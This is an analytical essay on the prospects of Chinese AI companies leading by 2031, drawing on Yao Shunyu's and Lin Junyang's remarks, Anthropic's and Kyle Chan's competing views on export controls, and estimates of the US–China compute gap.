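Companies that come second don't have to repeat the failures of those that went first. Yao's example was pretraining, which is technically very hard. Since others had shown that it worked, Chinese researchers were confident of mastering it within a few months. They could then make it cheaper. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao says that once a paradigm exists, Chinese teams can do better locally with "very few GPUs".

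Yao also expected progress to be gradual. He said models for business were improving steadily, without much radical innovation, because companies kept enlarging pretraining and then trained the models carefully on real tasks. He thought models that learn by themselves would also arrive gradually. When progress is gradual, a good engineering team can start late and still compete. If it stayed gradual until 2030, a Chinese company might take the lead without inventing anything fundamental.

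### What China would need

Yao's first condition was the ability to make enough advanced chips. He said China was already strong in electricity and infrastructure, and that the bottlenecks were software and production capacity, above all lithography. Researchers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so an equally powerful Chinese chip can still be harder to use. China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine by January 2026, but the machine had not produced a working chip and might not until 2030, according to a Reuters report republished by TechCentral.

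The second condition was a business market that pays for good models. American companies were more willing to pay, so many AI products for work still came from the United States. Yao thought a Chinese company would find it very difficult to build such a business purely at home, but it could also sell abroad. David Cheng, an American venture capitalist, toured Chinese AI companies in 2026 and came to a similar view. 虎嗅's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Cheng's notes, describes overseas sales as the companies' main way to make money.

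The third condition, which Yao considered the most important, was more people willing to bet on unproven methods. With more chips and richer customers, Chinese companies could follow faster, but they would still be waiting for others to find the next method. Yao thought China already matched or beat the United States in some aspects of business, industrial design and engineering. The remaining question was whether it could lead a new paradigm, which he said was possibly "the core issue".

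When Li Guangmi asked about research culture, Yao said that people in China preferred safer problems, and that few wanted to work on long-term memory or continual learning because nobody knew how to do it or whether it was possible. He also said that Chinese laboratories, except DeepSeek, cared too much about leaderboards. A leaderboard can only rank models on a task that someone has already defined, and Yao had said earlier on the panel that nobody yet knew what task would prove that a model had taught itself. He thought Chinese companies differed partly because they had started on this work in 2023, a year after OpenAI.

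Yao called this third problem subjective, but a shortage of chips can produce the same caution. Cheng heard that Chinese laboratories lacked the compute for exploratory pretraining runs that might fail. At Tsinghua in November 2026, Yao described another example from his own career. After inventing ReAct, he tried to train a model with 13 billion parameters on examples of the method, and the results were so poor that he doubted his judgment as a researcher. He later realised that the model may have been too small, according to 凤凰网. A researcher who can run only small experiments may therefore abandon a good idea. More chips would let laboratories risk more failed experiments even if their researchers became no braver, so China's progress on the third condition depends partly on the first.

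### Ten tasks a day

An example Yao gave earlier about business customers shows why his second condition matters more than it first appears. He imagined an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine of them and might cost $200 a month, while a weaker one can do five or six and might cost $50 or $20. Geopolitechs reports the comparison as nine tasks against five, but the argument is the same.

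The salary comes to about $800 per working day, or $80 per task. Three more finished tasks a day are worth about $5,000 a month, while the better model costs at most $180 more. Even a much smaller difference in ability would justify the price.

The employee also does not know which tasks the weaker model has failed, and so has to check all ten. Suppose that checking a task takes half as long as doing it, and that the employee must redo every failed task from scratch. Checking all ten then takes as long as doing five. A model that gets 8.5 right on average saves the time of 3.5 tasks, and one that gets 5.5 right saves only half a task. The better model saves seven times as much time, although it succeeds only about one and a half times as often. If checking took a fifth as long as doing the task, the better model would save less than twice as much time as the weaker one. Yao's point is therefore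 stronger for work that is slow to check, such as a long financial analysis, than for code that a computer can test automatically.

Being a close second can thus mean earning far less. The leader collects most of the money, which it can spend on chips and research, and learns from its customers' work. The American researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, counted this feedback among the advantages of closed American models, according to 虎嗅's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026). This is a problem for Yao's forecast, because a company that waits for others to prove a method will often be second, and Yao himself says that business customers pay a premium for the leader's product.

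Yao has since qualified the point. In June, he said that in today's China, a small model that performed as well as a large one might be worth far more than a slight improvement in how a large model handles long tasks. 量子位's *姚顺雨现身！公开回应腾讯AI落后了吗？* (2026) records the remark, which he made in a conversation with Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business. In November, he estimated that a company with a new capability leads for only three to six months before equivalent products push the price down. A follower can therefore win customers for work that several models already do well. But if the leader adds a valuable new capability every few months, it can keep charging a premium for the latest one.

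### Cars, apps and a moving target

Yang Qiang, comparing AI with the internet and WeChat, also described China as a country that starts late and wins on execution. Yang saw AI as a technology rather than a finished product, and expected China's many talented people to push it to its limits.

A more detailed version of the manufacturing argument appeared in May, after a group of Americans in the AI industry visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. 虎嗅's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) compares these organisations to Toyota, which responded to scarce resources by learning to build better cars at lower cost and eventually overtook Detroit. The visitors estimated that China had an eighth of America's usable AI compute, which they thought should have left its models more than two years behind. They estimated the actual lag at six to eight months and attributed the difference to greater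 efficiency.

That is good evidence that Chinese companies make the most of their chips, but weaker evidence that they will overtake anyone. Toyota had decades to improve on a familiar product because what drivers wanted from a car changed slowly. WeChat also had time, and it ran on the same kinds of phones and servers as its American counterparts. The Chinese government blocked Facebook, which helped WeChat dominate its home market but would not help a company lead the world.

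Electric vehicles are a better precedent for overtaking rivals through a change of technology than through copying. Chinese carmakers had struggled for decades to match the best foreign petrol engines. They moved ahead after the industry began switching to batteries, which made much of their rivals' expertise less valuable. The equivalent in AI would be a new method that made a large stock of chips less useful. That could happen, but Yao himself thought OpenAI was most likely to produce a new paradigm.

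People in the field disagree about whether AI methods will stay stable long enough for Chinese companies to catch up. Yao said in June that the methods had become very mature. Researchers once had to invent a separate technique for playing Go or translating text, he said, but pretraining and the training that follows it now worked like a "universal hammer", and finding good problems was now harder. Tang Jie had told the January panel that he was very confident major new paradigms would emerge within the year. Lambert described Chinese laboratories as efficient fast followers, but expected the generally accepted gap between them and US laboratories to grow to six to nine months, or even a year, over the following twelve months. In the longer run, he thought China might overtake the United States if its own chips gave it enough compute.

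Even if Yao is right about the methods, he could be wrong about who will lead. A carmaker that reaches its rivals' standard can start selling, because that standard will be much the same next year. But the best AI models can keep improving quickly even when everyone knows the basic methods, so a follower needs more and more compute to avoid falling further behind.

### How far Yao and Lin disagree

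If Yao meant that a Chinese company would probably lead if China met all three conditions, he may not have disagreed much with Lin. If each condition independently had a 60% chance of being met in time, China would have about a 22% chance of meeting all three. Even if a Chinese company were then certain to lead, and had no chance otherwise, the overall probability would be close to Lin's 20%.

Meeting one condition would make the others more likely to be met, though, because paying customers would help to fund chips and risky research. Yao also didn't treat all the conditions as necessary. He said that solving the chip and software problems "would be a huge help", and that the question was whether China could cope if compute "ultimately becomes the bottleneck". He gave his forecast before the obstacles, which suggests that he had already allowed for them.

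Yao was therefore probably more optimistic than Lin, though the difference may be smaller than it seems from their two answers. Both worried about chips and thought young people in China were, or could become, more willing to take risks. They disagreed about how much a country could achieve before solving these problems. Yao was impressed by how far Chinese companies had come with few chips, while Lin was more struck by how much research the Americans could do with their larger supply.

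Yao also never explained how a company would go from following quickly to inventing new paradigms. China needs people who can invent them only if following quickly is not enough to take the lead, and in that case its record in manufacturing is weak evidence of its chances. A company that had caught up would at least have more money and experience with which to try something new.

### Yao's work at Tencent

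Yao joined Tencent in September 2025, three months before his appointment became public, according to 凤凰网. His team rebuilt the computing systems for pretraining and reinforcement learning and changed how it chose data and tested models. He told Tong in June that there was no secret to this, and that the algorithms were the relatively simple part.

The first major result was Hy3, which Tencent released in full in July. It has 295 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token, which saves compute. That month, Tencent merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao. Yonglong Tian, a former colleague of Yao's at OpenAI, became head of multimodal models, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

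A preview of Hy4 followed on August 28, with 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them in use at a time, according to Tencent (2026). The company launched the finished model on November 4 and made it available to download on November 20, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports. Tencent called it one of the world's leading open-source models. In a blind test that Tencent helped run, 213 finance professionals judged models on 579 tasks from their work. Hy4 scored 3.04, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 2.97, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 2.68. All four models are Chinese, so the published scores do not show how Hy4 compares with the best American models.

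Hy4 supports Yao's claim that a Chinese team can catch up quickly, at least with its domestic rivals. There is less sign so far of the risk-taking that he ranked highest. In June, he said he wanted to build a lasting organisation in China that gave equal weight to basic model training, products and the search for new paradigms. He admitted that China was probably not doing enough of the last. 凤凰网 judged that by November his team appeared to be concentrating its resources on known directions, and asked how much room this left for research whose value nobody could yet explain. The team is also trying to use its models to improve the next ones, but said this work was at an early stage.

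Chips remain a problem too. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on November 21, a developer asked why Hy4 was so much smaller than the models with three to five trillion parameters that ByteDance and Moonshot were working towards. Yao's team replied that a well-made smaller model could beat a larger one, but promised that its next model would be significantly bigger. Three days earlier, Tencent's management had warned that newly tightened limits on advanced compute could delay that model. When another user asked whether the team could reach the frontier under such limits, it said it was making the most of the resources it had, according to Yicai Global.

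## Two views from outside the panel

Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu both described China's shortage of chips as a problem for China to solve or live with. Anthropic argues that the severity of the shortage depends largely on US policy, which could therefore make the American lead long or short. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also accepts that the United States has the best models, but in *China is running multiple AI races* he doubts that having the best model is the right measure of success.

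### Anthropic: the size of the lead is a choice

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, the United States leaves gaps in those controls or loosens them, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind.

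Anthropic tries to explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones when Chinese companies have so much less compute. It gives some credit to their talented researchers, but mainly blames two workarounds. Chinese companies obtain American chips anyway, by smuggling them or using data centres abroad, and they distill American models. If Washington closed both routes, Anthropic reasons, the lag should grow. Cutting off access to chips would also help to limit distillation, which itself takes some compute.

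After that, Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. This cycle speeds up as models do more of the research.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but another figure in the paper implies a similar range. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China under stricter controls. That would put China just over 12 months behind if compute grew tenfold a year, and about 21 months behind if it grew fourfold.

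This assumes that compute alone determines how good a model is, which is doubtful. Lin thought in January that the compute gap was already tenfold to a hundredfold. By the same calculation, Chinese models should have been at least a year behind, so something was making up much of the difference. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. The American visitors who compared Chinese AI companies to Toyota credited efficiency. If the visitors are mostly right, closing the loopholes would lengthen the lag by less than Anthropic expects.

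In Anthropic's first scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028, and its companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, China's models are nearly as good as American ones, and China puts them to use faster than the United States does. Alibaba and Huawei build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer cheaper models that are good enough. China can export its own older chips because American chips help meet its domestic demand.

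Even in this second scenario, Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones, although Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking America". A Chinese company could therefore have the most customers in the world in 2028 without having the most advanced models. But the period in Li's question begins only in January 2029, and a lead of a few months could disappear by 2031, while a two-year lead that was still growing almost certainly would not.

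### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells closed models, and the policies it recommends would hold back some of its competitors. Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that by July, Chinese models were competitive with American ones and much cheaper. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that month at roughly $12 per million tokens. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that this was close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models. K3 was therefore competing for some of the same customers. Anthropic would also lose few sales if relations with China worsened, since Yao had told the summit that Claude might not be accessible there.

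The paper discusses none of this. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues more broadly that many people who shape the discussion of AI have clear incentives to play down the best open models.

Anthropic could still be right. Lin, who worked for a Chinese competitor, gave a similar account of why compute matters. The claim about distillation needs more caution, because Anthropic says it is a victim of distillation and wants the government to punish the practice. OpenAI also competes with Moonshot, but its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

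### Whether export controls backfire

The strongest objection to Anthropic's plan is that a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that export controls have made large-scale compute harder to get and slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but may speed up China's chip industry later. The controls push Chinese AI companies to work with chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon and to adapt their software to Chinese hardware. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC.

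Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that China's chipmakers are still far behind. The timing shows that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls could still have added to its motivation. Chan also traces the ambition back decades and argues only that the controls made it urgent. The 41% is also ambiguous, because domestic chips will gain market share if a government keeps the best foreign chips out, even if the domestic chips do not get any better.

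William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, sees a second drawback to them, which is that American companies need revenue from Chinese customers to develop their next products. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives. But Reinsch does not favour selling freely either, because exports leak and China is now capable enough to make good use of them. Reinsch thinks the United States would do better to "run faster". The column was prompted by Washington's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

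Controls could help the United States at first and hurt it later. Suppose they cut China's compute to a third of what it would otherwise have been, but also made it grow 25% faster each year. After about five years, China would have as much compute as it would have had without the controls, and more from then on. If its compute grew only 10% faster, catching up would take between eleven and twelve years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the value of controls depends on when the United States needs its lead.

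Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, the delayed drawbacks of controls matter more and their early benefits matter less. He is sceptical of Anthropic's deadline. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's new paper is about 2028.

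The deadline in Li's question is January 2031. The main controls on AI chips date from October 2022, so they would begin to help China in late 2027 in the faster of the two invented cases, before Li's period starts, and only in 2034 in the slower one. If Washington tightened them in 2026, as Anthropic wanted, the extra restrictions would not begin to help China until 2031 even in the faster case. Tighter controls could therefore make a Chinese leader in AI less likely by the deadline, even if critics are right that controls backfire in the long run.

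### Chan: several races at once

Chan told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. But Chan thinks Chinese companies and officials care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and building AI into physical products.

Quantization makes a model more efficient by storing its parameters as less precise numbers. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 50 at four, so it can run on fewer chips. Moonshot built quantization into the training of Kimi K2 Thinking so that the model would work well at four bits. American companies use the technique too, and Chan notes that very low precision can make a model worse.

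Chan's evidence of adoption is that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, has said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. For physical products, Chan cites humanoid robots from Unitree, which says it built more than 5,000 of them in 2025, and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Chinese phones with such assistants have already had trouble getting access to WeChat. Chan thinks American companies still have the best self-driving technology and robotics models, but may struggle to match Chinese production.

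Diana Choyleva of the research firm Enodo Economics argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* (2026) that China is showing it can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. She adds that wide deployment may matter more to Asia than who has the smartest new model. Osaji (2026) similarly suggests in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that a country could dominate AI without having the strongest model.

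Wide use could also help Chinese companies improve their models. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* describes how open models spread through factories, which then produce specialised data for training better ones. Yao had made a similar point about office work at the summit, saying that a start-up has to buy examples from a few data suppliers, whereas a company with 100,000 employees can learn from its own.

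Open weights may ease the conflict Lin described between serving customers and doing research. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough compute to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own chips, but Moonshot then gives up some of the revenue. Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more money directly from their models.

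It is also unclear how good China is at adoption. Ding, a critic of Anthropic's argument, thinks Anthropic overestimates China's adoption and points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Harvard's D3, an institute that studies business and technology, notes that AI deployment in China remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Downloads are weak evidence of adoption because they do not measure how much people use a model or what they gain from it.

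### What only the best model can do

Some of the benefits of AI need only a few people with an exceptionally good model, whereas putting a robot in every factory requires millions of machines. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A weaker model might have missed many of those bugs, no matter how many people used it. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American systems. Ding thinks this warning has some validity, but says it is unclear whether Chinese law would require the company to hand over what it found.

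AI research is another example. Before releasing its best model, a company can use it to build the next one. Yao told the summit that Claude had already written 95% of the code for "the Claude project itself", though he expected this kind of self-improvement to come gradually.

Ding expects even very capable AI to spread slowly, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, the team spent every Friday for a time cleaning up what Ding calls "AI slop". This is a good reason to doubt that an army or a whole economy could adopt a new model in weeks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI companies could, because they are much smaller and already organise their work around these tools.

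Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that benchmark leads change hands every month and bring no durable advantage. This may be true of individual companies, but a country can stay ahead while its companies take turns in first place. Chan told Congress that American models had a clear overall lead.

The summit's speakers also disagreed on this. Zhang Bo wanted AI to be broadly available, like water or electricity, while Yang Zhilin said intelligence was not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. Cheap and reliable suppliers should do well if Zhang's comparison holds commercially. If Yang is right, customers with difficult work will keep paying for the best model, as in Yao's example of the employee with ten tasks a day.

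### Evidence for each view, and where Lin and Yao stand

Anthropic's view would gain support if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and China's lag then grew over the next year or two. If the lag stayed the same, efficiency would better explain China's progress. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports that analysts said Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead and showed the limits of chip controls. This does not settle the matter, because Anthropic could reply that the controls still had many loopholes.

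The best evidence for Chan's view would be companies becoming more productive with cheap Chinese models, or large numbers of paying customers switching to them from American ones. The view would be weaker if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, as Anthropic says they are starting to do.

Lin agrees with Anthropic that more compute leads to more discoveries. Anthropic rejects Lin's hope that scarcity might force Chinese companies to innovate, arguing that finding better algorithms also takes compute. Chan's account of efficiency is closer to Lin's hope. Lin's work at Alibaba also fits what Chan describes. Phone makers asked the Qwen team for a model small enough for their devices, and friends in Pakistan asked for one that understood Urdu. Lin could expect Qwen to spread around the world and still give a Chinese company only a 20% chance of leading.

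Yao's first condition was a breakthrough in lithography, which Anthropic wants Washington to prevent, partly by restricting older machines and their maintenance. Like Chan, Yao cared about adoption, and he told the panel that the most meaningful thing China could do today was to teach people to use AI better.

Adoption might eventually give China the lead, but perhaps not within the period of Yao's forecast. A paper led by Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong found that China was ahead in energy and AI applications, and the United States in advanced chips and AI infrastructure. According to Chow (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, Li Cheng and two co-authors thought that China could end American dominance in AI within 10 to 20 years, whereas Li Guangmi had asked about three to five years.

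## How large the compute gap is

Lin Junyang claimed that the United States had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than China, or between ten and a hundred times as much. Most estimates of the ratio from late 2026 are between seven and ten, at or just below the bottom of Lin's range, and none is close to a hundred.

Reports of the summit differ on what Lin was comparing. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes a comparison between American and Chinese AI labs, while the translated transcript reads more like a comparison of countries. The compute ratio between two companies can be much larger or smaller than the ratio between their countries.

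### Counting chips from outside

Researchers can estimate a country's compute from chips or from buildings. The first method multiplies the number of chips sold of each type by that type's performance. It misses the many chips that reached China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. (The industry often measures large stocks of chips by the electricity they draw.) A count of the chips located in China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

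The second method starts with satellite images. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, covers one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from coloured smears over the fans on its cooling towers. Spinning fans leave these smears because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch estimates how much power a building can use from its cooling equipment, then combines this with Huawei's disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips to estimate the compute inside. It assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the area. If the true rate were 60%, the estimate would be about 27% too high.

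Epoch's result for August 2026 was 81,000 "H100 equivalents", up from 19,000 in June 2025. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a common unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they convert other chips to this unit by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Epoch's totals imply that one H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Epoch expects about 76,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips to add 37,000 H100 equivalents to the site in 2028, so each counts as about half an H100.

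Top speed is an incomplete measure, because a chip does less useful work when it has poor software or has to wait for data from memory or other chips. If half of China's H100 equivalents were domestic chips that achieved only half as much in practice as the conversion implies, a measured American advantage of eight to one would actually be nearly eleven to one.

Even for data centre capacity, which is simpler to measure, published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis. Its own count of more than 1,000 facilities gives China over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. The US total is only 2.3 times China's, but these figures include data centres unrelated to AI. China has plenty of electricity and buildings, but is much further behind in the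 computing hardware it can install in them.

### The ratios

The national estimates are closer together. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China. Two weeks earlier, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) had put the advantage at about nine to one. Late in the year, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that the ratio for nationwide use was nearer eight to one, and that the five largest American developers had about ten times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier estimated five to one.

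These figures may be less independent than they look, because anyone estimating China's compute is likely to draw on the same few chip counts. The apparent rise from five to between seven and nine is also weak evidence that the gap has grown, since the figures may measure different things.

The ratio is larger for a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. A country could make up for smaller sites by having more of them, so this comparison is a better guide to how much compute one developer could use in one place than to national totals.

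The table also converts each ratio into orders of magnitude by taking its base-ten logarithm.

| What is compared | Source | US advantage | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
| The two countries | AI Futures Project | 5 times | 0.70 |
| The two countries | Freedom Frequency | 7 times | 0.85 |
| The two countries, compute in use | Institute for Progress | 8 times | 0.90 |
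| The two countries | Parrack | 9 times | 0.95 |
| The five largest developers in each country | Institute for Progress | 10 times | 1.00 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14 times | 1.15 |

Lin's lower figure was therefore about right, or slightly too high. His upper figure, a hundredfold gap, is hard to reconcile with the chips already in China. A hundred times China's 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips would be 150 gigawatts, nearly three times the capacity of all American data centres. The United States could have a hundred times China's compute only if it used all its data centres for AI, its chips were almost three times as efficient as the ones in China, and China had no other AI chips. Lin may have been comparing individual companies, and a small Chinese start-up could well have a hundredth of Google's compute.

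The two company figures in the table could both be right if one Chinese company had much more compute than the others. Suppose that five American companies have 20 units each, while one Chinese company has six and four others have one each. The American companies would have ten times as much compute in total, but each would have only 3.3 times as much as the largest Chinese company. China's compute may be concentrated in this way, since Everlyn and colleagues found that the largest tenant leases a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. Li Guangmi asked whether one Chinese company could lead, so the smaller ratio may be the relevant one for that question.

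Forecasts of chip production show a gap close to Lin's upper figure. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, published in September 2026, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. For 2028, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined ratio of about a hundred. China also has other chipmakers and foreign chips, and Nvidia sells outside the United States, so the gap between the two companies' production is larger than the gap between the compute the two countries can use. But if China had to rely on Huawei for most of its new chips, the national ratio would rise towards the production ratio as older chips became a smaller share of the total.

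### Spending

Spending gives a rough check on these estimates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest American cloud and internet companies, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, Chan writes, while Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. The four American companies average about $160 billion each, nine times Alibaba's average of about $18 billion a year. Microsoft's AI spending in 2025, roughly $80 billion, was only four and a half times Alibaba's yearly average, so the ratio depends heavily on the year and the company.

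The AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If no American company paid the extra cost, American companies would have bought about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year, which is close to the national estimates.

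Epoch AI estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion. At that price, Alibaba's entire three-year budget would pay for about eight such sites, which together would have a little over half the compute of Colossus 2. Alibaba will not spend everything on Huawei's chips at 2026 prices, so its budget could buy considerably more compute than this.

The difference in private investment is larger still. Fortune (2026), citing a Stanford report, gives $285.9 billion for American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion for Chinese AI, a ratio of 23. These figures exclude state funding and what companies such as Tencent spend from their own profits, so they are a poor measure of compute but a better guide to the position of start-ups. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan blamed the start-ups' shortage of compute on limited capital as well as export controls. The Reuters phrase "strapped for cash" may therefore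 have been more accurate for companies like Zhipu and Moonshot than for Alibaba.

### What a tenfold gap buys

The same amount of compute produces a better model each year because developers find better algorithms and training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and then fitted the equation

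C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differed in size but shared the same training recipe, so differences in compute could explain their scores. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

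At that rate, a tenth of the compute is enough to reach the same capability after log 10 / log 6 years, or about 15 months. A hundredth is enough after about 31 months. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because the central estimates for the three Llama families were four, five and twenty, and the full range ran from one (no improvement) to fifty. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

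| Gap in training compute | Efficiency grows 4× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 7 times | 17 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 31 months | 18 months |

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers get each improvement as soon as American ones do. It also assumes that an improvement helps small training runs as much as large ones, which is often false. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run a hundred thousand times larger four times as efficient. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Tencent's Hy3, uses only some of its parameters for each token. If real improvements help larger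 runs more, the developer with less compute gains less from them and needs longer to catch up.

A country's stock of chips is also different from the compute used in one training run. A Chinese company could put a larger share of its chips into one model than an American rival does, and so train it with more than a tenth of the rival's compute.

The table also makes the wait too long by assuming that the Chinese developer's compute stays fixed, when in practice both sides keep buying chips. In the equation, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.39 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year from compute and algorithms together. A developer with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would therefore be about eight months behind, and one with a hundredth about seventeen months behind.

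With compute growing four- to tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be 12 to 20 months behind if algorithms stayed the same. Improvement in algorithms shortens that to about eight months, within the six to nine months by which Wang thinks American labs lead. The small lag in Chinese models is therefore roughly what one would expect if Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms. Keeping up with the algorithms is an achievement, and copying may be part of how they do it. But each six-month delay in learning new methods would add only about three months to the lag, so even developers who were fairly slow to learn them could stay within a year of the frontier.

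### Faster research and more copies

Lin was more concerned with finding new methods than with matching existing models. Extra compute helps researchers find new methods too, but running ten times as many experiments at once does not make research ten times as fast, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Parrack suggests that an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if the two labs' models were equally capable.

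That is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute doubles the speed. A tenfold advantage would then make research a little over three times as fast, and a hundredfold advantage about ten times. If an American and a Chinese company were racing to make the same discovery and their chances depended only on speed, the Chinese company would win about 34% of the time with a 3.5-fold compute gap, 24% with a tenfold gap and 9% with a hundredfold gap. Lin's 20% looks less generous on these numbers than it would if discoveries rose in proportion to compute. Real odds would be lower for any one Chinese company, since it would have to beat several American rivals, and higher for Chinese companies as a group.

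Parrack also argues that with nine times the compute, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good and equally efficient model, whether to do research or to serve customers. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same absolute amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. A company that caught up on quality could still be unable to serve as many people.

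### Training a Claude model with less than expected

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

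Many took far less, according to comments by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Someone points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

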